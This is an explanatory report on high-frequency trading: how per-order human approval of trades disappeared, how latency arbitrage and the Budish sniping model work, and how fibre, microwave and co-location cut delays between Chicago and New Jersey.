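# How the race for speed in electronic trading removed human approval of each order

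## How a trading order is handled, and what approving each one meant

High-frequency trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures and other securities by computer programs that react to news and price changes within a small fraction of a second. Nobody reads each order before the program sends it. Firms compete to get their orders to an exchange first, and they measure their leads in microseconds (millionths of a second) and nanoseconds (billionths). By 2010 some programs could send several thousand order messages to a market in less than a second, according to *Principles for Direct Electronic Access to Markets* (2010), a report by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators.

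In older markets, a client told a broker what to buy or sell, and the person at the broker's firm who took the order could decline to send it. Per-order approval means that a person looks at each order and decides whether to send it to the market. It is hard to tell how much of its disappearance the race for speed explains, partly because people use "approval" for several different acts, and partly because some traders never needed anyone's approval.

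### One client's order

Before 1995, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, investors typically telephoned or visited a broker's representative, who executed the order for them. Suppose a client telephones to buy 500 shares in a company, each trading at about $20. The representative notes the account, the share, the quantity and the type of order. In *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange*, Keith and Grody explain the two main types: a market order fixes the time (now) and accepts whatever price is available, while a limit order fixes the price and lets the time vary. This client wants the shares now, so she gives a market order.

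Before releasing it, the representative, or a colleague on the firm's trading desk, had some questions to settle:

1. Authority: does the caller own the account, or act for the owner with permission?
2. Credit: can the account pay roughly $10,000? The broker normally has to make good a client's trade if the client does not, so its own money is at stake.
3. Size: did the client mean 500 shares, or 50, or 5,000?
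4. Price: if she has named a limit, is it anywhere near the market?

This sequence is inferred rather than documented. Desks will have varied, and an experienced representative probably took in size and price at a glance. There is better evidence for what the desk checked, from the tests that regulators required once orders no longer passed through it. SEBI's *Introduction of Direct Market Access facility* (2008), a circular from India's market regulator, let brokers give institutional clients a route to the exchange "without manual intervention by the broker". It required the broker's computers to test every order's quantity, price range, value and credit before releasing it, and the broker to authorise each user at the client's end.

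Having a person handle an order did not guarantee that it was checked. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities, a large Japanese brokerage, meant to sell one share for a client at 610,000 yen and instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at one yen. The exchange's rules did not allow the firm to cancel the resulting trade, and the firm took a heavy loss. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later used the case to argue for automation in its rule proposal, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It said that a system that compared the order's price with the quoted price would have stopped the order. SEBI likewise counted fewer manual entry errors among the advantages of letting clients send their own orders. Human handling therefore introduced some mistakes as well as catching others.

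After the representative released the order, many more people handled it. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) of the 1980s, as Keith and Grody describe it, the order reached a booth at the edge of the trading floor by telephone or printer. A floor broker carried it to the post where that share traded. The specialist, a member of the exchange responsible for keeping an orderly market in the share, stood there with a crowd of other brokers. The floor broker traded with one of them, or left the order with the specialist if the market had not reached the order's price. An exchange employee recorded the trade for the public ticker, and the floor broker's booth reported back to the firm that had sent the order. Both sides then sent their details to a clearing corporation, which compared them before money and shares changed hands.

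The people who carried an order decided how to fill it, with whom and at what price, but not whether the client should be buying 500 shares. This distinction matters for dating the change, because exchanges replaced these people well before brokers gave up the power to refuse an order. From March 1976, the NYSE's Designated Order Turnaround system took orders electronically from member firms to the specialist. It accepted only 100 shares at first, but by 1989 it took market orders of up to 30,099. Such systems bypassed the firm's trading desk and its floor broker, according to a survey of automation by SEC staff (1989). A representative in a branch office could still question an order before typing it in.

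### What happens when the order arrives

An electronic exchange has no post and no crowd. Its matching engine, the computer that processes orders one at a time and pairs buyers with sellers, works from a limit order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. With invented figures, the book for the client's share might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares | Time of arrival | Owner |
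|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.03 | 500 | 10:00:01 | Pension fund |
| Sell | $20.02 | 400 | 10:00:12 | Market maker B |
| Sell | $20.02 | 300 | 10:00:09 | Market maker A |
| Buy | $20.00 | 300 | 10:00:05 | Market maker A |
| Buy | $19.99 | 600 | 10:00:02 | Private investor |

If the highest price a buyer offers is $20.00 and the lowest price a seller asks is $20.02, the two-cent gap is the spread.

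At 10:00:15 the client's market order for 500 shares arrives. The engine finds the lowest asking price, $20.02, which two market makers are offering. It fills the earlier offer first, so market maker A sells all 300 of its shares. Market maker B sells the remaining 200 and keeps 200 on offer. The client pays 500 × $20.02, or $10,010. The pension fund's offer is the oldest, but it goes unfilled because its price is a cent higher. Traders call this rule price-time priority because orders are ranked by price first, then by arrival time when prices are equal.

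If B's offer instead reaches the exchange a millionth of a second before A's, B sells 400 shares and A sells 100. A loses two thirds of its sale even though neither firm has changed its price or quantity.

The old trading floor did not rank orders strictly by time. When the NYSE introduced a product for trading whole baskets of shares in 1989, the SEC's staff noted that its priority rules would differ from those for other NYSE securities in this respect. The highest bid and lowest offer would come first, and orders at the same price would rank by when they were entered into the display unit, even if a broker had called out a competing order earlier in the crowd.

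A market maker is a firm that keeps offers to buy and to sell in the book and earns the spread, which is the difference between their prices. If a seller now sells 300 shares to A at $20.00, A has bought for $20.00 the same number of shares it sold at $20.02, and it has made six dollars, provided the price did not move in between. Investors pay the spread, which Keith and Grody call the price of having a dealer stand between buyer and seller. They defended the NYSE's floor partly by arguing that its specialists acted as dealers in less than 20 percent of the shares traded and that buyers and sellers otherwise met directly.

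### Latency and its units

Latency is the delay between an event, such as a price change, and the arrival of a firm's response at the exchange. It includes the time the news takes to reach the firm, the time the firm takes to decide, and the time the order takes to travel. The distance light covers in a given time helps show how short that time is, and it is also the farthest any signal can travel in that time.

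| Unit | Part of a second | Distance light travels in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | about 300,000 km, or seven and a half times round the equator |
| Millisecond | one thousandth | about 300 km |
| Microsecond | one millionth | about 300 m |
| Nanosecond | one billionth | about 30 cm |

A firm whose computers are 300 km from an exchange therefore cannot get an order there in less than a millisecond, however good its software.

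In the 1980s, automated systems still gave people time to respond. The Midwest Stock Exchange's system, which the SEC's staff described in 1989, showed each incoming order to the specialist for 15 seconds so that he could offer a better price. If he did nothing, the computer executed the order against him. Some twenty years later, Lee's *Land of Sponsored Access* put the average delay for a client sending orders through a broker's computers at four to eight milliseconds, and the time for a single automatic risk check at five to ten microseconds. About 2,500 consecutive trips of six milliseconds would fit into the specialist's 15 seconds, though the route into the market is only one part of latency.

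### Three things that people call approval

Under per-order approval, a person approves each order before it is sent, and the approval covers only that order. That person can refuse for reasons nobody wrote down beforehand, such as that the client sounds confused or placed what looks like the same order ten minutes ago.

Brokers still carry out post-trade review, the examination of completed trades, under their own rules. A supervisor who reads through yesterday's trades can question a representative, compensate a client or close an account, but cannot stop an order, because someone else already owns the shares.

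Advance approval covers a client, a program and a set of limits. IOSCO found that brokers generally vetted clients case by case before giving them a direct electronic route to the market, looking at their knowledge of market rules, financial experience, past sanctions, credit, proposed strategy and expected volumes. India's circular required much the same. It also required a security auditor to certify the software, and allowed only people authorised by the risk or compliance manager to set the limits. After that, an order within the limits went through automatically. If the client in the example had a ceiling of $50,000 per order, her $10,010 purchase would pass even if she was confused. People still exercised judgement, perhaps with more care than a busy representative taking orders by telephone, but they did so before the client had decided on any particular order.

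Electronic markets still have both advance approval and post-trade review. Of the three kinds of check, only per-order approval delayed the sending of orders, and this report is concerned only with its decline.

Some systems combined human and automatic handling. In POSIT, a service of the 1980s that paired institutions' orders for portfolios of shares, a computer found the matches, and a broker's representative then decided whether to let each trade go ahead as matched or call the customers first. FIX, the standard message format that brokers and clients use for electronic orders, has a field that lets clients choose how each order is handled. OnixS's *FIX 4.4 : HandlInst &lt;21&gt; field* lists its three values: automated execution with no broker intervention, automated execution with intervention allowed, and manual handling.

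### Where brokers had to approve each order

The clearest case of a legal duty is Canada's suitability rule, which required brokers to review every customer order, including those placed over the internet, against the customer's investment objectives and tolerance for risk. The industry called this step "order vetting". On 14 September 2000, regulators and the Toronto Stock Exchange released the online broker E*TRADE Canada from the duty, and its customers' orders began to go straight to the market (Nicholls, 2000, *E*TRADE Canada Relieved from Suitability Rule*). Each firm that wanted relief had to apply for it, give no investment advice and keep its execution-only business separate, according to Investment Executive's *CSA providing relief for online dealers and discount brokers*. In May 2001 the Ontario Securities Commission (2001) was still dealing with an application from one firm's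 discount division. It described the duty as judging the suitability of a "proposed purchase or sale", which places the judgement before the trade.

The Canadian rule protected clients from unsuitable investments and had little to do with protecting the exchange from mistyped orders. Delay was among the brokers' complaints, but they were concerned about ordinary investors waiting on busy days while prices moved, not about traders competing with rivals over microseconds.

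The practice lasted longer in India, at least for brokers' clients. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates wrote in April 2008 that an order was executed only after manual intervention by a broker, and a SEBI circular that month made the first exception, for institutions. This is evidence of how orders were handled, but it does not show that Indian law required brokers to judge each one on its merits.

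The American evidence is even less definite. The SEC's *Examinations of Broker-Dealers Offering Online Trading* (2001) reports that clients could send orders to brokers over dial-up connections from the 1980s and over the internet from 1995. These dates do not mark the end of approval because, as in Canada, a person might still have read an electronic order before it reached the exchange. The Los Angeles Times (May 2000) reported that SEC inspectors had found many Nasdaq dealers handling all their limit orders by hand. This does not prove that anyone approved those orders, since a clerk who enters an order in a book may have no say over whether it should go ahead. None of this evidence establishes a universal rule that a broker had to approve every order.

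### Traders who had nobody to ask

In all of these cases, the broker had reason to look at the client's order because it answered for the client's trades and, in some places, had to judge whether they were suitable for the client. But the old trading floors were also full of people trading with their own money. Cato Institute's *Electronic Exchanges Are Inevitable and Beneficial* contrasts the floor brokers, who executed orders for others, with the specialists on stock exchanges and the "locals" on futures exchanges, who risked their own capital to absorb imbalances between buyers and sellers. A local could buy without anyone approving each purchase, though the firm that cleared his trades might give a form of advance approval by limiting how much he could owe.

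High-frequency firms have mostly taken over the role of the locals, and they typically trade their own money. IOSCO describes how a proprietary trading group can become a member of an exchange and connect to its matching engine under its own name, with a clearing firm guaranteeing payment. A firm that instead reaches the exchange through a broker is that broker's client, and the broker is answerable for its orders. A member firm of this kind never had an independent person checking its orders, so when it has a program send them, it loses the trader's own decision to send each order and his chance to reconsider.

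## Why the first order to arrive takes the profit

Firms that trade their own money need nobody's permission to send an order, and nobody obliges them to hurry, yet they pay a great deal to save a few microseconds. News about companies is unlikely to be the reason. The economist Budish (2023) points out in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* that quarterly earnings come out about once every eight billion milliseconds, and after the market has closed.

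Much of the reward for speed comes from trading against offers already in the limit order book. A market maker sets its prices using what it knows at the time. When public news changes the security's value, the old offer becomes a stale quote, and anyone can briefly trade against it at a price everyone knows is wrong. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

### A price jump in Chicago

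The best-known example of the race comes from *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015). It involves two ways of betting on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a future, a contract whose value follows the index, which trades in Chicago. The other is SPY, a fund whose shares trade in New York at about a tenth of the level of the index. Because both follow the same index, their prices should rise together. At 1:51:39.590 p.m. Chicago time on 9 August 2011, the future jumped by about 2.5 index points before SPY moved.

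A jump of 2.5 index points makes a SPY share worth about 25 cents more. With invented quotes and ten competing firms, the next few milliseconds go like this:

1. Before the jump, a market maker in New York is offering to sell 500 SPY shares at $112.40.
2. The future jumps in Chicago. The news needs about four milliseconds to reach New York even at the speed of light.
3. When it arrives, all ten firms can work out that a SPY share is now worth about $112.65. The offer at $112.40 is stale.
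4. The market maker sends a message to cancel it. At the same moment, each of the nine other firms sends an order to buy at $112.40.
5. The matching engine takes the ten messages one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, the nine buyers find nothing left at that price. If a buyer's order comes first, that firm gets 500 shares for about $125 less than they are worth, and the other eight get nothing.
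6. The winner sells one futures contract in Chicago, which gains or loses about as much as 500 SPY shares do. It has now locked in its profit and does not need to care where the index goes next.

The size of the winner's lead doesn't matter. As Budish (2015) wrote in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*, "In a race, someone is always first (even if by a nanosecond)." Being as fast as its rivals doesn't protect the market maker either. If it races nine equally fast rivals, it sends one message to cancel its quote while they send nine to trade against it. Luck decides which message arrives first, so the market maker cancels in time in one race out of ten on average. With N equally fast firms, including the market maker, a rival reaches the stale quote first with probability (N−1)/N.

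This bothered economists because the news was public. Since the 1970s most of them have accepted some version of the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what everyone knows. An investor may profit from information that others lack, but public information is supposed to get into prices without anyone profiting from it. Here the price of SPY reflects the news only after someone has made $125 by trading on it.

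### How investors end up paying

The market maker has to recover its losses from these races somewhere else. To find out who pays, Budish and his co-authors modeled a market in which no one has private information.

The model has one security and a public signal of its value, which every trading firm sees at the same time. The signal jumps at random moments. Investors arrive at random, each wanting to buy or sell one unit, and have no information that the firms lack. The firms are indifferent to risk and can always sell a holding at its true value without cost. Sniping keeps competition from pushing the spread down to zero, even though a market maker in this model seems to have no expenses.

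Five quantities describe the outcome. The paper writes the first as λ_invest and the cost of speed as c_speed; single letters will do here.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| L | Investors arriving per hour | 400 |
| s | Spread | 2 cents |
| N | Number of fast firms | 10 |
| c | What each firm pays per hour to be fast | $40 |
| X | Total sniping prize per hour | $400 |

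The market maker's asking price is half the spread, s/2, above the security's value, so a jump in value smaller than s/2 leaves nothing to snipe. A bigger jump gives the winner the size of the jump minus s/2. The prize X is therefore the number of jumps per hour, times the chance that a jump exceeds s/2, times the average excess when it does. A wider spread makes X smaller.

One of the N firms acts as market maker and the others snipe. Each sniper wins one race in N. New firms keep joining until a sniper's winnings only just cover its cost of speed:

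X/N = c

The market maker earns half the spread from each investor who trades with it. Against that, it loses the prize in every race that a rival wins. It too must just cover its cost:

L × s/2 − X × (N−1)/N = c

The first equation lets us write X/N in place of c in the second. Moving the sniping losses to the other side then gives L × s/2 = X × (N−1)/N + X/N, and the two terms on the right add up to X. Since the first equation also makes X equal to N × c, the whole result fits on one line:

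L × s/2 = X = N × c

The amount investors pay through the spread equals the total profit available from sniping, which equals the total firms spend on speed.

For example, suppose 400 investors an hour each trade 100 shares, and the value of the share jumps by five cents 100 times an hour. If half the spread is h cents, investors pay 400 × h dollars an hour. A successful snipe earns 5 − h cents on each of 100 shares, so the prize is 100 × (5 − h) dollars an hour. The two amounts are equal when h is one cent, so the spread is two cents, and the investors' payments and the prize are each $400 an hour.

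If speed costs each firm $40 an hour, ten firms can compete without losing money. The market maker collects $400 from investors, loses $360 of it to the nine snipers, who get $40 each, and keeps the remaining $40. Each of the ten firms then spends its $40 on cables, computers and programmers' time, so none makes a profit and investors' money covers all the spending on speed.

The damage is worse for large trades. When the price jumps, a market maker offering 200 shares can lose twice as much as one offering 100, but it does not earn twice the income, because many investors want only 100. Suppose that a quarter of the investors in the example want a second hundred shares. The market maker's income on the second lot then comes from 100 customers an hour instead of 400, while the price jumps just as often. To break even on those shares, it needs a half-spread of two and a half cents instead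 of one. Budish and colleagues therefore argue that sniping makes markets thin as well as widening the spread.

### Why getting faster does not end it

None of the terms in L × s/2 = X = N × c measures speed. If all ten firms become ten times faster, the race is decided by tenths of milliseconds instead of milliseconds. X remains $400, because the value of the share still jumps by five cents 100 times an hour and the market maker's cancellation must still arrive before nine orders.

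Cheaper technology does not narrow the spread either. If the cost of keeping up falls from $40 an hour to $20, the prize supports twenty firms instead of ten. Together they still spend $400 an hour, and the spread stays at two cents.

The firms would do better if they all agreed to stop upgrading, but each of them has a reason to break such an agreement. Suppose that a supplier offers the ten firms a faster connection for $10 an hour. Holding the spread at two cents, one of the nine snipers can expect these hourly takings after paying for the upgrade, but before paying for the equipment it already has:

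| | All its rivals buy the upgrade | None of its rivals buys it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm buys | $30 | $390 |
| The firm does not buy | $0 | $40 |

The firm does better by buying in either column. Every other sniper faces the same table, so they all buy, and each ends up with $30 instead of $40. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The market maker faces it too. If it declines the upgrade while the snipers accept, it still collects $400 from investors but loses it all because it now loses every race. After the upgrade, being fast costs each firm $50 an hour, which ten firms cannot recover from a $400 prize. Two leave, and the remaining eight spend $400 in total.

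A firm can drop out of the race. In the model, a firm that was only breaking even loses no profits by leaving. Its departure doesn't slow the others down, and if it leaves a gap, another firm can fill it. But a firm that pays for most of the race and still arrives late will lose money. A market maker would be in this position if it kept its fast connections but held every cancellation until a person had approved it. Waiting for approval would lose the firm money even though cancellations reduce its risk, because snipers would buy the shares before anyone had finished reading.

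Menkveld and Zoican argue that speeding up the exchange itself, rather than the firms that trade on it, may widen the spread. On a faster exchange, a market maker's quote is more likely to meet a fast speculator and less likely to meet an ordinary investor, which shifts the balance between L and the sniping prize against the market maker. *Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican 2014) adds that market makers can also earn more in such a market by watching for others' stale quotes while posting their own, which widens the spread further. The result that nothing changes when everyone gets faster therefore applies to firms racing on a given exchange, and it may understate the harm from some exchange upgrades.

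### What happened to the Chicago–New York trade between 2005 and 2011

To see whether real markets behaved like this, Budish and his co-authors searched exchange message records, timed to the millisecond, for every moment when a trader could have profited from a price gap between the S&P 500 future and SPY. Their data run from 2005 to 2011, so they describe an earlier stage of the race.

| | Finding |
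|---|---|
| Median duration of an opportunity, 2005 | 97 milliseconds |
| Median duration of an opportunity, 2011 | 7 milliseconds |
| Median profit throughout the period | about 0.08 index points per unit traded |
| Estimated value of this one pair | about $75 million a year |

A firm that needed 50 milliseconds to respond could have caught the typical opportunity in 2005, but by 2011 it would have arrived long after the typical opportunity had gone. Seven years of competition had, in the paper's words, "only raised the bar for how fast one has to be". The winner's profit had hardly changed. It was small, at less than one cent per SPY share, but the opportunities kept recurring. Their number rose and fell with market volatility, as one would expect if price jumps create them.

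This is roughly what the model predicts. However, the data cover only one pair of securities, and do not by themselves establish that sniping sets the spread or that investors bear the entire cost. They are stronger evidence against the theory that competition gradually erodes the profit, because one would expect some sign of erosion over a period in which the typical opportunity became about fourteen times shorter.

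In the same records, the future and the fund move almost perfectly together over a day, an hour or even a minute, but hardly at all over a few milliseconds, so there is always something to race for. Correlation measures how closely two prices move together, on a scale from 0 for unrelated movements to 1 for prices that move in step. In 2011, the median correlation was only about 0.10 over intervals of ten milliseconds and 0.008 over one millisecond.

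Part of this loss of correlation is unavoidable, since Chicago is about four milliseconds from New York at the speed of light. But shifting the clocks to allow for the journey still left the correlation at one millisecond near zero. The two securities trade in separate order books, so when the price in one moves, the price in the other doesn't follow until somebody sends a message. Pairs of related shares, such as the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's, also lost nearly all their correlation at very short intervals.

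As traders got faster, the prices of the future and the fund took less time to adjust to each other. But in every year, the correlation between them vanished over short enough intervals, so the fastest firm had a gap to exploit.

In 2005, when the data begin, the typical opportunity in this trade lasted 97 milliseconds, about a quarter of the 400 milliseconds or so that a blink takes. No person could have read an order in that time, so whatever took people out of this particular trade must have happened before 2005. The later fall to seven milliseconds came from machines competing with each other.

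Critics of the race for speed did not want to bring back human traders. "We are not nostalgic for the era of human-based trading," Budish said in Newswise's *Two from Chicago Booth Win AQR Insight Award for Research*, where he separated the benefits of information technology from the race for speed. He expected algorithmic firms to keep playing a critical role even if exchanges stopped rewarding tiny leads by grouping orders into frequent auctions. His argument explains why firms that already use computers keep paying to make them faster, but it explains much less well why they started using computers.

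### Other races

The S&P 500 pair is unusually easy to study, but Budish lists dozens of other closely related pairs, such as gold futures and a fund that holds gold, or Treasury futures of different maturities. A single security traded on two exchanges is an even simpler case. If SPY's price changes on one exchange, the quotes on the other are stale. Firms also race to respond to Federal Reserve announcements and company press releases.

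Firms also race when no quote is stale. Exchanges set a minimum step between prices, commonly a cent for American shares, so two market makers trying to offer the best price often offer the same one, as the two at $20.02 did in the earlier example. Arriving first would then be profitable even if no news ever came. The sniping model therefore leaves out part of why firms buy speed.

### Objections to the model

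In real markets, a market maker may be trading with somebody who has found out that a company is in trouble, so it widens its spread to protect itself. It also takes a risk by holding shares it has not yet sold. The model leaves out both problems, which might seem to exaggerate the importance of sniping.

The model leaves these things out on purpose, to test whether a spread would survive under the conditions most favourable to a market maker, with every standard reason for one removed. A spread does survive, and the paper presents sniping as an additional source of it, on top of private information and the cost of holding shares. This seems a good answer to the charge that the model is unrealistic, but the equation L × s/2 = X is exact only inside the model. In a real market, sniping accounts for part of what investors pay, and the size of that part has to be measured. Later work with exchange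 message data put it at roughly a third of the effective spread, according to Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading*.

Kuhle (2022), in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, suggests that a large investor may have caused the jump in the future's price, which the model treats as public news from outside the market. An investor who wants to buy a lot of the S&P 500 might split the purchase between Chicago and New York to get a better price. The two orders travel over ordinary networks and arrive at different times. A fast trader sees the first order push up the price, guesses that a second is on its way to the other exchange, gets there ahead of it, and sells to the investor at a higher price.

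Kuhle considers an investor in Albany, New York, whose orders take an average of 51 milliseconds to reach New York City and 103 to reach Chicago, though both times vary widely. The fast trader can get between the two cities in about four milliseconds. If the investor sends both orders at once, the fast trader can exploit 96 percent of such trades. The investor can reduce the cost by delaying the New York order, so that about 98 percent of the trades show up first in Chicago, where the market is deeper and being detected first is cheaper. Kuhle sees support for his account in the 2015 paper, where 88.56 percent of the opportunities began with a price change in Chicago.

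The resemblance is not very strong evidence. Budish and his co-authors explained their figure by saying that traders regard the Chicago future as the place where the price of the S&P 500 gets worked out, so news of any kind would tend to show up there first. The investor in Albany is also an odd example, because anyone with enough money to move the S&P 500 future by 2.5 points would probably use a broker with a much better connection. Kuhle is surely right that some price jumps begin with somebody's large order, and in those cases the investor who sent it pays directly, without a market maker in between. He would let investors choose the exact time at which each exchange executes their orders, so that both halves happen together. Until they can, the fast trader who arrives first takes the profit under either explanation.

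The model's assumption of free entry is harder to defend. It assumes that any firm willing to pay c can join the race, and that firms keep joining until nobody makes a profit. Chicago Booth reports that in the later message data, the top six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of all race wins and losses. This concentration suggests that entry is restricted, although it does not prove that other firms could not get in.

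Much of the model holds even without free entry. A firm can choose between making markets and sniping, so the two must pay equally well. If sniping paid better, the market maker would stop quoting and start sniping; if it paid worse, the snipers would start offering investors a narrower spread. Equal pay means that L × s/2 − X × (N−1)/N = X/N, which again gives L × s/2 = X for any number of firms above one. If only six firms can enter the market in the example, investors still pay $400 an hour, of which the firms spend $240 on speed, at $40 each, and keep $160 as profit. The claim that the whole prize goes on speed no longer holds, so an estimate of X is an estimate of the most that firms would be willing to spend, and they may spend much less.

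The model also assumes that firms are identical, although real ones are not. The authors chose this assumption because it makes their conclusion harder to reach, since a fast firm would be expected to beat a slow one. In the model, sniping continues even when the market maker's technology is exactly as good as its rivals', so the market maker cannot solve the problem by catching up.

Suppose instead that one firm is always the fastest. If it acts as market maker, it cancels its quotes in time and nobody can snipe it. The slower firms would lose every race to it, so in the example they need a spread of two cents to break even. The leader therefore doesn't need to charge much less than that. Investors pay nearly the same $400, and most of it becomes the leader's profit. Its rivals can take some of that profit only by becoming faster than the leader.

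In the model, investors only accept other people's offers. In the order book described earlier, though, a pension fund and a private investor had posted their own offers alongside those of the market makers. Such investors can earn the spread when somebody trades with them, but their offers go stale on the same news, and they are usually less able to cancel in time.

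## Co-location, fibre, microwave and hardware: how the delay was cut

To cancel a stale quote in time, or to trade against someone else's, a firm has to shorten the whole path from the news to the matching engine. In the S&P 500 trade the news starts near Chicago, and the exchanges that trade SPY keep their matching engines in New Jersey, just outside New York. The delay has four parts:

| Part of the delay | What happens | Rough size |
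|---|---|---|
| Between the cities | News of the price change travels to New Jersey | 4 to 8 milliseconds |
| Inside the data centre | The signal runs along cables between the exchange's computers and the firm's | 5 nanoseconds per metre |
| Inside the firm's machine | The firm's computer reads the news and writes an order | Once microseconds, now as little as 10 nanoseconds |
| At the exchange's gateway | The exchange accepts the order and passes it to the matching engine | Varies with the exchange and the traffic |

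The trip between the cities takes by far the longest, but firms that rent the same line receive the signal at the same time, so the shorter delays elsewhere determine which firm acts first. Two firms can receive a signal from more than a thousand kilometres away and finish a few nanoseconds apart.

### Between Chicago and New Jersey

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the future trades, has its matching engine in Aurora, Illinois, and Nasdaq has one in Carteret, New Jersey. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, put the shortest distance between them along the Earth's surface at 1,179 km. Light travels at 299,792 km per second, so it needs 3.93 milliseconds to cover that distance. A beam sent straight through the Earth would save only about three microseconds.

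Light travels more slowly in glass, by a factor called the refractive index, which is about 1.47 for ordinary telecoms fibre. A signal in a perfectly straight glass cable would therefore take 3.93 × 1.47, or about 5.8 milliseconds. Real cables follow roads and railways, so the signal takes longer.

| Route | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Fastest fibre, April 2010 | 7.25–7.95 |
| Spread Networks fibre, from August 2010 | 6.65, later 6.55 |
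| Microwave networks licensed by September 2012 | 4.2–5.2 (estimated) |
| Best microwave network expected | 4.03 |
| Light in a straight line | 3.93 |

Spread Networks built its fibre line for traders, with a shorter route and faster equipment than its competitors had. Its quoted time of 6.65 milliseconds is measured from a data centre in Chicago itself, about 60 km closer to New Jersey than Aurora is. Light travels about 1,350 km through glass in that time, while the straight-line distance from the data centre is about 1,120 km. Bends in the route and equipment delays account for the difference. The line cost about $300 million by press estimates, and it saved traders between 0.6 and 1.3 milliseconds.

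Laughlin and his co-authors could test the suppliers' claims against trading records. Over 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012, they looked for every millisecond that ended with a new price for the future. Price increases alone occurred about 10,000 times a day. They then counted the SPY shares that traders added to or removed from Nasdaq's order book in each of the 30 milliseconds before and after. When the future rose, traders bought up the SPY shares on offer and posted new bids. The earliest clear response came after six or seven milliseconds in the autumn of 2010, and after three or four by August 2012.

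A response after three milliseconds can't be a reaction to news from Chicago, since light needs 3.93 milliseconds to make the trip. Some firms must have been predicting the next move in Chicago, or sending orders to both places at prearranged times. Part of the fall in response times therefore reflects good guesses or planning, and the trading records alone would exaggerate how much faster the links had become.

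### Why microwave beat glass

Microwaves travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, and a chain of radio towers can follow a straighter line than a cable. Every operator needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission, which publishes the location of each link. Laughlin and colleagues used these records to reconstruct 15 complete routes, many of them registered to companies whose names didn't identify the users. A licence doesn't prove that a link was operating, but together with the trading records, the licences are good evidence that microwave caused much of the fall in delay after early 2011.

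Each tower needs a clear line of sight to the next, so the curve of the Earth limits the distance between them. Halfway along a 60 km hop, the ground bulges about 72 metres above a straight line between the two ends. The atmosphere bends the signal slightly downwards, which reduces the effective bulge to 54 metres. The width of the beam requires another 27 metres of clearance, and trees and buildings another ten, so the antennas have to be more than 90 metres up. With ordinary towers, a route of nearly 1,200 km needs about 20 hops.

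Every hop costs time, because a radio has to receive the signal and send it on. The time that a network loses against the ideal is:

excess delay = (number of hops × delay per radio) + (extra distance ÷ speed of light)

Two of the licensed networks show how much this varied. The figures assume a delay of ten microseconds per radio and a construction cost of $250,000 per hop.

| | Jefferson Microwave | SW Networks |
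|---|---|---|
| Hops | 20 | 77 |
| Extra distance | 9 km | 150 km |
| Delay from radios | 200 microseconds | 770 microseconds |
| Delay from extra distance | 30 microseconds | 500 microseconds |
| Excess delay | 230 microseconds | 1,270 microseconds |
| Approximate cost of building | $5 million | $19 million |

The better network was about a millisecond faster and cost roughly a quarter as much. Most of the network builders seem to have chosen one tower at a time, each in roughly the right direction from the last, which produces a zigzag. A computer search over whole routes found thousands of shorter routes using existing towers.

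The radios also had to change. Most models on sale in 2010 held back a batch of data at each hop to correct errors, which added tens of microseconds and sometimes thousands. Within two years, at least 13 manufacturers had developed faster radios for this market. Removing error correction makes a link less reliable, and rain already disrupts microwave signals. Economists later used the disruptions caused by rain as a natural experiment.

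### What microwave did to the fibre

The first microwave route could have been working by early 2011, on a rough estimate from the licence dates. If so, Spread's line had been the fastest for only about half a year. After that, a firm relying on the fibre received the news more than a millisecond after its rivals on microwave, too late to win a race for stale quotes. The $300 million cable had lost its main selling point, speed, to microwave networks that cost about $8 million each.

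The fibre was no longer the fastest route, but it still had some value. All 15 microwave networks together could carry about 3.4 gigabits a second, while fibre carries terabits, hundreds of times more. A firm could send the few most important numbers by microwave and use the fibre for everything else, and as a backup in storms.

Laughlin and colleagues estimated that the Chicago–New Jersey race cost more than $500 million in total. The fibre cost about $300 million, and the rest was for building the microwave networks and running them for five years. They estimated that the trading profit at stake in SPY alone was of the same order of magnitude.

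### Hollow-core fibre

Hollow-core fibre is meant to carry signals about as fast as they travel through air, with the capacity of a cable. The light travels down an air-filled channel, held in by a fine glass structure around the channel. Light takes about 4.9 microseconds to travel a kilometre of ordinary fibre and about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre of hollow-core fibre, a saving of roughly 1.6 microseconds, or a third.

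Hollow-core fibre still has to follow the ground. If it replaced 1,350 km of glass fibre between Chicago and New Jersey, a signal would take about 4.5 milliseconds to make the trip. That would be faster than any glass cable and some of the microwave networks of 2012, but slower than the better ones. Hollow-core fibre makes more sense over short distances where traders want both speed and capacity.

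Hollow-core fibre is in use on the trading link between Shenzhen and Hong Kong, two neighbouring cities that each have a stock exchange. Over a 50 km cable, it cuts the one-way trip from about 245 microseconds to 167. Nobody in 2005 would have noticed that saving, but a firm whose machine responds in tens of nanoseconds would lose to rivals that had it.

### Inside the data centre

Co-location means renting space for a firm's computers inside the exchange's data centre. It removes nearly all the distance between the firm's program and the matching engine. The New Jersey exchanges are in separate data centres up to 50 km apart, and a signal takes at least 250 microseconds to travel 50 km through fibre, so a firm that wants to be fast on all of them has to rent space in each.

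Customers inside the exchange's building could still face unequal delays. If one firm's computers are 20 metres from the exchange's equipment and another's are 120 metres away, the extra 100 metres of fibre adds nearly 500 nanoseconds each way, enough for the farther firm to lose every close race. Exchanges deal with this by giving both firms 120 metres of cable and coiling up what the nearer one doesn't need.

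CME moved its matching engine from Chicago to Aurora in about August 2010, but it kept renting customers space for their computers at the old site until 29 January 2012. For firms with a microwave tower near Aurora, news of a trade therefore went from Aurora to their computers in Chicago, then back to Aurora before heading east. Laughlin and colleagues estimate that this detour added up to half a millisecond, and their records show a possible drop in delay when the customers moved.

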